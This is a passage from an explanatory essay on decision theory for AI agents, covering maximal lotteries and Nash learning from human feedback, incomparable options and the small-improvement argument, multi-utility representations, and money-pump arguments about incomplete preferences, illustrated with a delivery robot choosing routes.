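To find this lottery for the robot, let a, b and c be the probabilities of routes A, B and C. The lottery's score is c − b against A, a − c against B and b − a against C. All three scores must be at least 0, so c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a. The only solution is a = b = c = 1/3.

When φ comes from majority margins, such a lottery is called a maximal lottery. Linear programming can find one efficiently (*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, 2023), and there is exactly one if an odd number of voters rank the options without ties (*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, 2021). Randomising isn't always necessary, because choosing one option for certain is a maximal lottery exactly when no other option beats it by a majority (*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, 2026).

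*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) characterises maximal lotteries by two conditions. The first is roughly that if two groups of voters would choose the same lottery separately, they should also choose it together. The second is roughly that adding near-copies of an option should not change the probabilities of the others, which is useful for an agent that generates many slight variations of the same policy.

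A maximal lottery is unbeaten only before the draw. If the robot draws A, C still beats A on two of the three criteria. The lottery is therefore easier to defend over many trips than for a single one, as is the coin toss between Left and Right.

### Training language models on comparisons

Developers often train language models by asking people which of two responses they prefer. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a scalar reward r to these answers with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that someone prefers y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model cannot represent cyclic preferences. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, it must also predict that about 78% prefer A to C.

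*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward with a model that takes two responses and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. Training becomes a game between two policies, which a policy wins by producing the preferred response. No other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time on average. Subtracting one half from each probability makes the comparisons skew-symmetric, so the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery over responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner, and credits Wang and colleagues with first studying this form of the learning problem.

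Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, a Bradley–Terry model gives B and C the same reward and A a lower one. The equilibrium policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Its responses win half the time against each of A, B and C, whereas a policy that always gives B wins only 40% of the time against A, and one that always gives C wins only 30% of the time against B.

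The equilibrium policy therefore improves the worst case, but it can do worse on average. Against an opponent that gives the three responses equally often, a policy that always responds with B wins about 53% of the time, while the equilibrium policy wins 50%. The worst-case guarantee is valuable to a developer who expects competitors to target the model's weaknesses, but its value is less clear for someone who wants one good answer.

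In practice, the game usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the model before this training. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty gives the game a unique equilibrium. But the penalty also changes the objective, so another policy may beat the trained one in the original comparisons.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward. If training always moves to the response that beats the current one, it cycles from A to C to B and back to A. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) presents one of the later algorithms for this problem. It measures progress by the duality gap, which is how much the players could still gain by changing their policies. The gap is zero at an equilibrium.

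*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which represents each response as a vector and compares two vectors with a skew-symmetric formula. In two dimensions, for example, three vectors 120 degrees apart can each beat the next. The paper also separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the winning margins of 20, 40 and 60 percentage points split into a transitive part, in which B and C both beat A by 20 points and tie with each other, and a cyclic part, in which each response beats the next by 40. A scalar reward can represent only the transitive part.

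### How much cycles matter in real data

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each person ranks the responses at random, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. It proves a similar bound for a model in which some responses are more popular than others. These results depend on assumptions about how people rank responses, so they don't measure how often cycles occur in actual training data. A cycle among poor responses doesn't affect the choice if another response beats them all.

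Evidence that individuals make cyclic choices is mixed. Goswami and colleagues report that Amos Tversky found cycles in choices between gambles in 1969, but that more recent experiments have not conclusively supported the finding. Language models can also make cyclic choices when researchers ask them to compare the same options repeatedly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as a mixture of several transitive orderings.

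If that explanation is right, it may be better to find out which ordering applies than to randomise. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB. The maximal lottery gives each person their favourite a third of the time, whereas a model that knew each person's group could always do so. But pairwise comparisons may not reveal the groups. In this example, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, and the same figure could come from identical people who each choose A two-thirds of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of preferences, and that developers need people to rank three or more responses at once. Without such rankings, developers have to make further assumptions, such as that there are only a few groups.

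## Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Each criterion in these methods can rank any two options, but combining the rankings is difficult. A designer may be unable to rank two routes overall. North uses 40 units of battery and has a disturbance of 3, while South uses 25 units and has a disturbance of 9. If the designer judges that neither is better, the small-improvement argument shows why it can be a mistake to conclude that they are equally good and give them the same score.

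### A saving too small to settle the choice

Suppose an engineer improves North by saving one unit of battery, and call the new route North-plus. If North and South were equally good, anything better than North, including North-plus, would also be better than South. But a designer who could not choose between North and South is unlikely to judge North-plus better than South just because it saves one unit of battery. If North-plus is not better than South, then North and South were not equally good.

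The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument to work on preferences. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. In 1986 Joseph Raz applied it to value, with the example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly better legal career would still not seem better than the musical one. Ruth Chang later named the argument.

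Raz turned the pattern into a test, which Andersson and Herlitz quote in *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection of essays. Two options pass the test if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. Philosophers often call such options incommensurable rather than incomparable, because some use "incomparable" for only one explanation of the pattern.

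A large enough improvement does settle the choice. If North used less than 25 units of battery, it would beat South on both criteria. To see how large the improvement must be, suppose the designer thinks that one unit of disturbance matters as much as between 2 and 3 units of battery, and has no more precise view. Each exchange rate w in this range gives every route a score, battery + w × disturbance, where lower is better.

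| Route | Cost at w = 2 | Cost at w = 2.5 | Cost at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-plus | 45 | 46.5 | 48 |
| North | 46 | 47.5 | 49 |
| North-minus | 47 | 48.5 | 50 |
| South | 43 | 47.5 | 52 |

South ranks first of the routes at w = 2 and last at w = 3, while North-plus ranks above North at every rate. North's battery use would have to fall to 37 for North to rank at least as high as South at every rate in the range, or rise to 43 for South to rank at least as high as North at every rate. Between those figures, small improvements leave the two routes unranked.

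### What the missing ranking could mean

Philosophers disagree about what explains this pattern. Raz thinks that neither route is better and that they are not equal, so no comparative relation holds between them.

Another possibility is that one exchange rate is correct and the designer doesn't know which. If the correct rate is 2.2, South is better than both North and North-plus, whatever the designer thinks. The small-improvement argument then fails, because "neither seems better" does not imply "neither is better". Andersson and Herlitz reply that more study or expert advice would not settle the hardest cases. Their example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French Forces and caring for his mother. This reply counts against ordinary ignorance as the explanation, but not against a ranking that nobody can discover.

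John Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. "Better", like "bald", has borderline cases. On one standard theory of vagueness, every rate from 2 to 3 is an acceptable way of making "better" precise. North is better at some of these rates and South is better at others, so it is neither true nor false that North is better. But at each rate North is better, worse or equal, so it is true that one of the three relations holds, even though nothing determines which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument in its title can't distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability in a stricter sense.

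Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity, which holds between options that are comparable but neither better, worse nor equal. Her argument starts with a case where one option is plainly better, as North would be if South used 60 units of battery. South's battery use then falls one unit at a time to 25. Chang claims that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different options incomparable if they were comparable before. So North must still be comparable with South when South uses 25 units.

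A critic can reply that one unit of battery makes the difference in this model, just as one hair would on any precise definition of baldness. If South used 28 units, no exchange rate in the range would favour it over North, but at 27 units a rate of 2 would. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument is consistent with vagueness, but gives separate arguments against the vagueness reading. One is that stipulating an answer to a hard comparison can leave open the substantive question of how the options compare.

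Broome's case for vagueness in Andersson and Herlitz's collection used to rest on what he calls the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if North is definitely not better than South, but South is not definitely not better than North, then South is definitely better. If there were a zone in which it was definite that neither route was better and that they were not equal, a gradually improving South would leave it by becoming a borderline case of "better than North". North would still be definitely not better than South, so the principle would make South definitely better, which contradicts its being a borderline case.

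Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. In an example from Luke Elson, a traveller prefers large countries to all others and has no other preferences about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is indefinite whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, which would make it definitely large rather than a borderline case.

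Broome relies more on gradation. As South improves, it should come closer to being better than North before it is definitely better. Vagueness explains this, since South has the lower cost over half the range of rates and would have it over two-thirds of the range if it used 24 units instead of 25. However, a defender of parity can use the same measure. Wlodek Rabinowicz treats options as on a par when it is permissible to prefer either, and an improved South would come first in more of the permissible rankings. Broome concedes that other accounts could supply a gradation with more assumptions, so gradation supports vagueness but does not settle the matter.

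The explanations suggest different next steps for a designer. If the rate is unknown, the designer can look for evidence, for example by asking residents. If "better" is vague, any rate in the range is acceptable. If no further fact exists, research won't produce a ranking, and the designer needs a rule for choosing without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two standards for such a rule. Under optimisation, a choice must be at least as good as every alternative, which neither North nor South is. Sen's weaker standard, maximisation, requires only that no alternative be better, and both routes meet it.

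### Many utility functions that must agree

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that an agent can compare any two lotteries. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed what remains when this assumption goes. The agent then has a set U of utility functions instead of one. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, state the result for finitely many outcomes, where lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when

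Σ p(z)u(z) ≥ Σ q(z)u(z) for every u in U,

with each sum running over the outcomes z. If two functions in U disagree about which lottery is better, the lotteries are incomparable. If every function gives them the same expected utility, they are equally good.

For the robot, U contains the negative of the cost at every exchange rate from 2 to 3. Checking rates 2 and 3 is enough, because the cost at any rate between them is a weighted average of the costs at those two.

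The earlier version of continuity required some mixture of a better and a worse lottery to be exactly as good as the one between them. If preferences are incomplete, there may be no such mixture, so continuity needs a new form. The new version requires that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, and both sequences converge, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.

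The proof for finitely many outcomes resembles the one for Hausner's theorem, and each axiom has a geometric role. We call the difference p − q acceptable if p is at least as good as q.

1. By independence, whether p is at least as good as q depends only on the direction of p − q, so any positive multiple of an acceptable difference is acceptable.
2. With transitivity, the sum of two acceptable differences is also acceptable. The acceptable differences therefore form a convex cone.
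3. Continuity makes the cone closed, so it includes its boundary.
4. A closed convex cone is exactly the region where a collection of half-spaces overlap. The direction perpendicular to the edge of each half-space gives one utility function.

Completeness would require that, for any difference and its reverse, at least one be acceptable. The cone would then be a half-space with a single utility function, as in the original theorem. Hausner kept completeness and dropped continuity, which gives a list of utilities compared in order of priority. Here the utilities have no order of priority, and two options can be ranked only if no two utilities rank them in opposite ways.

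Dubra and colleagues also prove that the set is unique, except for changes that leave every comparison the same, such as rescaling a function or adding the average of two functions already in the set.

Some people may not accept one consequence of independence. Suppose South-plus is a version of South that saves one unit of battery, and two policies depend on the same coin toss.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
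|---|---|---|
| Improved | North-plus | South-plus |
| Original | South | North |

Whichever way the coin lands, the two policies' routes are incomparable, so the improved policy's route is not better. Yet the improved policy costs one unit less on average at every exchange rate, so by the theorem it is better. Caspar Hare, who introduced examples of this type in 2010, also concluded that one should take the improvement. Anyone who thinks a policy can be better only if it does better on some side of the coin must reject independence or deny that only a policy's lottery over outcomes matters.

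In 1962, Robert Aumann had proved a weaker result about preferences over lotteries without assuming completeness. His theorem gives one utility function whose expected value is higher for p whenever p is better than q, and the same whenever they are equally good. The converse can fail. The cost at w = 2.5 provides such a function for the robot. If another route's cost is no higher than South's at every rate from 2 to 3, and lower at one or more of those rates, then it is also lower at 2.5.

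### What a single number leaves out

Even without lotteries, an agent can always complete a partial ordering. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial ordering has a complete extension, which keeps the original comparisons and adds the missing ones. The proof takes an incomparable pair, x and y, and places x above y. It then places everything at least as good as x above everything that y is at least as good as. This cannot reverse an existing comparison, because y would already have to be at least as good as x. With finitely many options, repeating the step ranks every pair. The infinite case needs the axiom of choice.

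If the only settled comparison among the robot's routes is that North is better than North-minus, there are three ways to extend that preference to a full ranking without ties, with South first, second or third. An extension can rank either member of an incomparable pair above the other, so adopting one means making a decision that the original preferences did not contain.

Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, infers from Szpilrajn's theorem that any incomplete preference has at least one utility function. This doesn't follow, because the theorem guarantees only a complete extension, which may have no scalar representation. For example, the lexicographic ordering of the plane is already complete, so extending it changes nothing, and no real-valued function represents it.

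A Richter–Peleg representation gives a better option a higher number and equally good options the same number, but places no condition on incomparable pairs. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2026) characterises exactly which relations have one. No chain of "at least as good" comparisons may return to its starting point through a strict preference. This condition is enough for countably many options. Relations on larger sets must also meet a second condition, which reduces to Debreu's when the relation is complete.

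Inferring preferences from the number produces errors. In the table below, Twin is a second route with the same battery use and disturbance as North.

| Pair | Costs at w = 2.5 | Actual relation |
|---|---|---|
| North-plus and North | 46.5 and 47.5 | North-plus is better |
| North-plus and South | 46.5 and 47.5 | Incomparable |
| North and Twin | 47.5 and 47.5 | Equally good |
| North and South | 47.5 and 47.5 | Incomparable |

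Under a single utility function, a difference of one between two options can mean that one is preferred or that there is no preference, and a difference of zero can mean that they are tied or incomparable. A set of utility functions distinguishes these cases, but it gives an optimisation program no single quantity to maximise.

If the robot maximises a Richter–Peleg number, it still never picks an option that is worse than another on the menu, but it may overlook acceptable options. With the cost at 2.5, it would always take North-plus over South, although South is not worse. Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a transitive relation has any Richter–Peleg representation, then for each menu it has one that is highest at exactly the unbeaten options. The representation may have to change with the menu, because the "not beaten" rule can fail Sen's condition beta, and then no single ordering fits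 it.

### Unbeaten, or best under some utility function

A designer who uses a set of utility functions can let the robot take any option that no other option beats. In the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which an option is admissible only if it is the best available according to at least one function in the set.

The two rules differ on Left, Right and Centre, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for the two streets. Suppose every weighting is allowed, with weight w on the first street and 1 − w on the second. As before, no weighting makes Centre best, so Levi's rule permits only Left and Right. But Centre is ahead of Left when w is below 0.4 and ahead of Right when w is above 0.6. Neither Left nor Right beats Centre at every weighting, so the "not beaten" rule permits all three.

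Both rules permit both routes from every pair, so tests on pairs would not reveal which rule the robot follows. The rules differ only when all three routes are available. Aizerman and Malishevski's theorem implies that the "not beaten" rule is also a union of favourites, so at least one of its orderings must put Centre on top. No weighted sum of the two streets' scores produces such an ordering.

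Levi's rule also can't be reduced to asking whether some utility function favours one option over another. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares two pairwise tests for agents that have several probability distributions in mind. Requiring all the distributions to agree preserves transitivity but can lose completeness, while requiring only one preserves completeness but can lose transitivity. Transitivity also fails if an option only has to be cheaper at one exchange rate. North-minus is cheaper than South at w = 3, and South is cheaper than North at w = 2, but North-minus is not cheaper than North at any rate. Levi's rule applies each utility function to the whole menu, so it never selects North-minus when North is available.

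When some weights can be zero, Levi's rule can permit an option that is worse than another on the menu. Suppose the menu also includes a route scoring (10, 2), which is better than Left. If all the weight is on the first street, the two routes tie for best, so the rule still permits Left. A designer can prevent this by first removing any option that is worse than another, or by allowing only positive weights.

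Randomising removes most of the disagreement between the rules. A fair coin toss between Left and Right has a higher expected score than Centre on both streets, so both rules reject Centre. More generally, suppose the agent can mix finitely many policies freely, only expected utilities matter, and the set of utility functions is closed, bounded and convex. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, for each option that is best under none of these functions, some mixture has higher expected utility under all of them.

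Without randomisation, the choice depends on what the weights represent. If one weighting is correct but unknown, a designer who maximises the expected score will use the average weight and never select Centre. A designer who wants both streets to have some peace on every trip has a reason to keep Centre. A set of weighted sums does not capture that reason, because that reason is not about how much each street matters.

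### Whether an optimising agent can recognise a hard choice

Some researchers conclude from incomplete preferences that AI systems need a different kind of objective. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Peter Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He drew on theorems in population ethics showing that no ordering of populations satisfies all of several conditions that most people find compelling. He proposed using partial orderings, or probability distributions over complete orderings, so that the conflict between the conditions appears as uncertainty about some comparisons.

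A partial ordering avoids the contradiction by leaving some pairs of options unranked, but the system may still have to act. If it always picks one option and its choices satisfy alpha, it behaves as though it had a complete ranking, and the impossibility theorems apply to that ranking too. Eckersley's proposal therefore makes a practical difference only if, when options are unranked, the system can do something other than pick one, such as presenting several to a person.

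Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current agents cannot recognise when options are incomparable. Agents with several objectives usually either combine them into a weighted sum or list the Pareto-optimal options. A weighted sum ranks every pair, so it never treats two options as incomparable. A Pareto list doesn't identify incomparable options either, because its members may also be equally good or clearly ranked. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto-optimal if they are separate objectives, although the first is clearly better.

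Wang expects this to cause three problems. Designers may have to give an agent exact weights when no exact weights are correct. People may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. And an agent that learns from people's choices may misread them. For example, a record that someone chose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday doesn't show whether they preferred Lisbon, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference only after deliberation.

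Language models complicate the argument because they can readily describe a choice as hard. Wang replies that a model giving advice about Lisbon is predicting text rather than weighing its own objectives. High entropy, where an agent's probabilities are spread over several actions, is not a reliable sign of a hard choice either, because ties and ordinary uncertainty also produce it.

Wang also doubts that behaviour alone can reveal incomparability, and this is partly right. If an agent reports every option it would accept, the small-improvement test can distinguish incomparability from a tie, because an agent that regarded North and South as equal would accept only North-plus once the saving became available. But the test can't distinguish incomparability from uncertainty about the correct exchange rate, since an unsure agent might accept the same routes as one that found them incomparable.

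Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. If all the models score one option higher, the agent prefers it; if they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent; and if they disagree, the choice is hard. This is a multi-utility representation with a finite set of functions. Two models with exchange rates of 2 and 3 would both score North and Twin equally and North-plus above North, but they would disagree about North-plus and South, so that choice would be hard. Each model is an ordinary optimiser, so the obstacle is the reliance on a single objective rather than optimisation itself.

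Wang presents the proposal as conceptual and does not test it. A designer would still have to decide where the range of weights ends, and a sharp limit of 2 may be as hard to defend as a single rate of 2.5. Learned models can also disagree because they were trained on too little data. More data should reduce this disagreement but would not remove a range of permissible weights. Until there is enough data, the agent could classify a choice as hard when it only lacks information.

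Chang has proposed that a machine that recognises a hard choice should stop and wait for a person to decide. Wang objects that this would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could make it dangerous. The alternatives are to pick arbitrarily or to resolve the choice, which Wang defines as forming a preference through deliberation. People sometimes resolve hard choices by reconsidering their aims. Wang argues that no known AI system can change its objectives as autonomously as people can, and that a system with this ability might adopt objectives its designers would reject.

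The robot could easily carry out the formal part of resolving a choice. After taking North over South, it could discard every exchange rate below 2.5, and it would then rank North-plus above South. This rule might also prevent a series of choices from leaving it with a worse route. Wang would not count this as resolution, because a person wrote the rule and the robot did not revise its aims through deliberation. A designer may consider it an advantage that a delivery robot follows a written rule instead of revising its own aims.

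## Whether incomplete preferences lead to losses over a sequence of choices

If the robot has a range of exchange rates instead of a single one, several acceptable choices in a row can leave it with a worse route than it could have had. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude from such losses that an agent's preferences ought to be complete. If they are right, a designer should use only selection rules that follow a complete ordering.

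### Two swaps that waste a unit of battery

A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Suppose the robot is about to take North, and a dispatcher offers it two swaps.

1. The robot may keep North or swap it for South. It ranks neither above the other, so it may swap.
2. If it swapped, it may keep South or swap it for North-minus. Again it ranks neither above the other, so it may swap.

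After both swaps the robot has North-minus, which is North with one unit of battery wasted. Neither swap replaced a route with a worse one. A robot that regarded North and South as equally good would have refused the second swap.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) distinguishes pumps that force a loss from pumps that only permit one. In a forcing pump, rationality requires the agent to go along with every step. Cyclic preferences make a forcing pump possible. Suppose an agent prefers route A to B, B to C, and C to A, the cycle that majority counting over three criteria produced. The agent starts with A, and the dispatcher first offers to replace it with A-minus, a slightly worse version of A that the agent still prefers to B. If the agent refuses, the dispatcher offers B, and if it refuses again, C. Accepting any offer ends the series.

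An agent that looks ahead knows it would accept C at the last step, because it prefers C to A. At the second step, it is therefore choosing between B and C, and would accept B. At the first step, it is choosing between A-minus and B, so it accepts A-minus, even though it could have kept A by refusing all three offers.

The robot with incomplete preferences is in a better position because it can stop at North or South without acting against any preference, so the two swaps are not a reliable way to exploit it. But if the robot picks arbitrarily whenever it has no preference, the designer can't rule out the loss.

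### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson argues that the mistake in the two-swap pump is the first swap. By the second swap, North is no longer available, so having given it up is irrelevant, and South and North-minus are both acceptable. This relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. The first swap, however, could lead to North-minus, which is worse than North, and could not lead to anything better than North. A cautious robot would therefore keep North.

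This caution avoids the loss from the two swaps, but Gustafsson uses it to build a forcing pump. The robot holds North and knows that it will get up to four offers. Accepting one ends the series.

| Offer | Route offered in exchange for North | Battery | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North-minus | 41 | 3 |
| 2 | North with two units wasted | 42 | 3 |
| 3 | South | 25 | 9 |
| 4 | South with one unit wasted | 26 | 9 |

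With exchange rates from 2 to 3, every version of North in this example is incomparable with both versions of South. The robot works backwards:

- At offer 4, it might keep North or accept the worse version of South.
- At offer 3, refusing could therefore lead to something worse than South and nothing better than South. Caution requires the robot to accept South.
- At offer 2, the real choice is between North with two units wasted and South. The robot might take either.
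- At offer 1, refusing could therefore lead to something worse than North-minus and nothing better than North-minus. Caution requires the robot to accept North-minus.

So the robot must accept the first offer, although it could have kept North by refusing all four. Gustafsson doesn't claim that anyone is likely to make such offers. The argument is based on the assumption that an agent's rationality cannot depend on which situations it happens to face, so one possible forced loss is enough to show that the preferences are irrational.

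Even if this argument succeeds, it supports only a complete ordering, which may still be lexicographic. Gustafsson calls his argument for continuity "almost a money-pump argument". An agent that puts safety first will pay a fixed amount to remove any chance of a catastrophe, however small. But it gets a lower risk in return, so it isn't paying for something it could have had for free.

### Refusing anything worse than an earlier option

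Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes blocking these pumps with the rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the two-swap pump, the robot turned down North when it took South, so it must now refuse North-minus.

The rule also changes the reasoning about the four offers. By offer 4, the robot has turned down South, so it can't accept the worse version of South and must keep North. At offer 2, it has already turned down North-minus, so it can't accept an even worse version of North. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to North or South. Neither is worse than North-minus, and North is better, so a cautious robot now refuses the first offer.

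Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X, which it prefers to Y, and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule requires it to choose Z, which would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, so the agent would have foreseen that turning down X could only lead to something worse, and would have taken X.

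An agent with cyclic preferences cannot avoid a loss as easily. To keep A, it would have to plan to refuse every offer, and then refuse C at the last step even though it prefers C to A. Following a plan while preferring to abandon it is a form of resolute choice. Gustafsson argues that this is irrational, because the agent's current preferences already take into account everything it cares about.

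That objection does not apply to Thornley's rule. Gustafsson also considers a milder approach, in which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson accepts that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but doubts that it does. South is no longer available at offer 4, so it is hard to see why having turned South down should count against a slightly worse version of it.

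A designer does not have to settle this dispute, because Gustafsson asks what rationality requires and the designer wants to know what the robot will do. A robot whose software enforces the rule avoids the loss, even if breaking the rule would have been rational.

Thornley mainly disputes the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" show that agents risk such losses unless they maximise expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and found none that proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern losses. The complete class theorem covers policies that do worse than another in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent that can safely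 have incomplete preferences.

### Choosing among whole plans

Remembering rejected options does not prevent every loss. Suppose the robot starts with North-minus and can swap it for South, then swap South for North. If it refuses the first swap, it is left with North-minus when it could have had North. It has not broken Thornley's rule, because the only route it turned down was South. To avoid this loss, it has to consider the second swap when deciding whether to make the first.

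Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule for choosing among whole plans. At each step, the agent removes any plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan exactly as good as one it has removed. From the rest, it picks a plan that was not worse than any other plan at an earlier step. In the two-swap pump, both remaining plans are acceptable at the second step, but the one that ends with North-minus was worse than keeping North at the first step, so the robot keeps South. If the robot starts with North-minus, it rejects the plan to keep it because another plan leads to North.

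Petersen proves that an agent following this rule always ends with an outcome that no other available outcome beats. The theorem assumes finitely many steps, all known to the agent, and preferences that stay the same. The preferences need not be transitive, but they must not contain a cycle that includes a strict preference. The result holds whether the agent reconsiders all its plans at each step or works backwards from the end.

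Similar results hold for problems with chance events. For an agent that reconsiders its plans at each step, the result also requires the assumption that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This assumption excludes cases in which someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction. The result for an agent that works backwards doesn't require it.

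Petersen also proves that when there are no chance events, an agent that considers only the current offer cannot be forced into a loss. This is consistent with Gustafsson's four offers, because a short-sighted robot would refuse to exchange North for North-minus. Gustafsson's robot accepts because it predicts that it might choose badly later. The forced loss therefore depends on both the robot's foresight about its later choices and the assumption that earlier options cannot influence those choices.

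### Markets, committees and contracts

John Wentworth originally argued that a system can avoid exploitation without complete preferences. His example was a financial market of traders who each maximise utility. Nobody can pump money out of the market, because the traders involved must agree to each trade. Yet no single utility function describes the market as a whole, because its choices depend on its past trades. He argued that any system with incomplete preferences that avoids exploitation works like a market or a committee whose members can each veto a change.

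The robot could be such a committee, with one member using an exchange rate of 2 and the other a rate of 3. The first prefers South to North and the second prefers North to South, so the robot keeps whichever it already has. It refuses the first step of the two-swap pump and loses nothing. But if it starts with North-minus, it also refuses to move to South, so it misses the chance to reach North.

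Nate Soares convinced Wentworth that the members of such a committee would do better by signing a contract. Wentworth and Lorell develop this argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) with an example about two people sharing a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If both give up these vetoes, they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. They also have a complete joint ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

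To see how the gain arises, suppose that on half of all mornings the robot starts with the route North-minus and may swap it for South, and on the other half it starts with South and may swap it for North.

| Policy | North-minus | South | North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Accept both swaps | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Accepting both swaps replaces North-minus with North and leaves the share of South unchanged, so both members of the committee gain on average. If the second kind of morning were three times as common as the first, the contract could still keep the share of South unchanged by allowing the swap from South to North with probability 1/3.

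Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a gain is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is incomparable with both. If no such trio exists, treating every missing preference as a tie gives a utility function. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to fill in the missing ones, possibly at random, until a utility function represents their preferences.

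However, the argument assumes that the committee looks ahead when signing the contract but considers only the current offer when trading. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest that the assumption fits cases where a designer, evolution or a training process shapes a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance.

A robot that plans for both kinds of morning can get the same gain without completing its preferences. It has four plans, because it can accept or refuse each swap. Refusing both is half a unit worse on average than accepting both, at every exchange rate, so the robot rejects that plan. None of the other three plans is better than another, so it may choose any of them. But it has to choose before it knows which kind of morning it will face, and then keep to its plan. If it waits until it knows, it can accept or refuse the swap on either kind of morning, so it may end up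 refusing both.

The contract also depends on knowing how often each offer will come. If only the swap from South to North comes up, the member who prefers South gives up its veto and gets nothing in return. Wentworth and Lorell note that members with different beliefs about future offers may find no probabilities acceptable to both, although bets might make up for this. They also note that members may learn new information that changes how much an option is worth for later trades, in which case the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. The members may also fail to agree on how to share the gains.

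The argument therefore gives short-sighted agents a reason to complete their preferences, but it doesn't show that agents able to plan must do so. In the discussion of Petersen's paper, a reader raised Wentworth's objection that small decision trees are poor models of real environments. Petersen replied that the theorems allow trees of any finite size, with any number of chance events. But the theorems require the agent to choose by comparing whole plans, which may be impractical when there are very many plans.

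### Whether the robot behaves as if its preferences were complete

Within a single decision tree without chance events, an observer cannot tell whether the robot's preferences are complete. Choosing a plan in such a tree amounts to choosing a final outcome, and for any outcome that no other available outcome beats, some complete ordering ranks it first. Once the robot has chosen a plan, the observer can predict its remaining choices from an ordering that ranks the plan's outcome first.

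Wentworth made a similar objection to Petersen's paper. He argued that the agent's actual behavior is what matters for safety, and that after choosing a plan the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that several plans were acceptable at the start, so the agent might choose differently if it faced the same decision tree again. A complete ordering that fits the agent's choices in one run may therefore not predict its choices in the next.

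Whether incomplete preferences lead to losses over many decision trees depends partly on whether the agent's memory carries over between them. Petersen considers an agent that faces unforeseen choices and never picks an option worse than one it knows it could have had. If no new options appear, the agent stays as free to choose as before. If new ones appear, it may have to choose one of two incomparable options because the other is worse than something it passed up. But it can still choose freely among incomparable options that are not worse than any other option.

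Petersen also proves a lower bound on the number of such options. The bound requires that the options fall into groups, where any two options in the same group are comparable and any two in different groups are not. The agent has at least as many freely chosen options as there are groups. This bound does not cover the robot, because a version of South that used only 10 units of battery would beat both North and South. It would therefore be comparable with each of them, but North and South would still be incomparable with each other.

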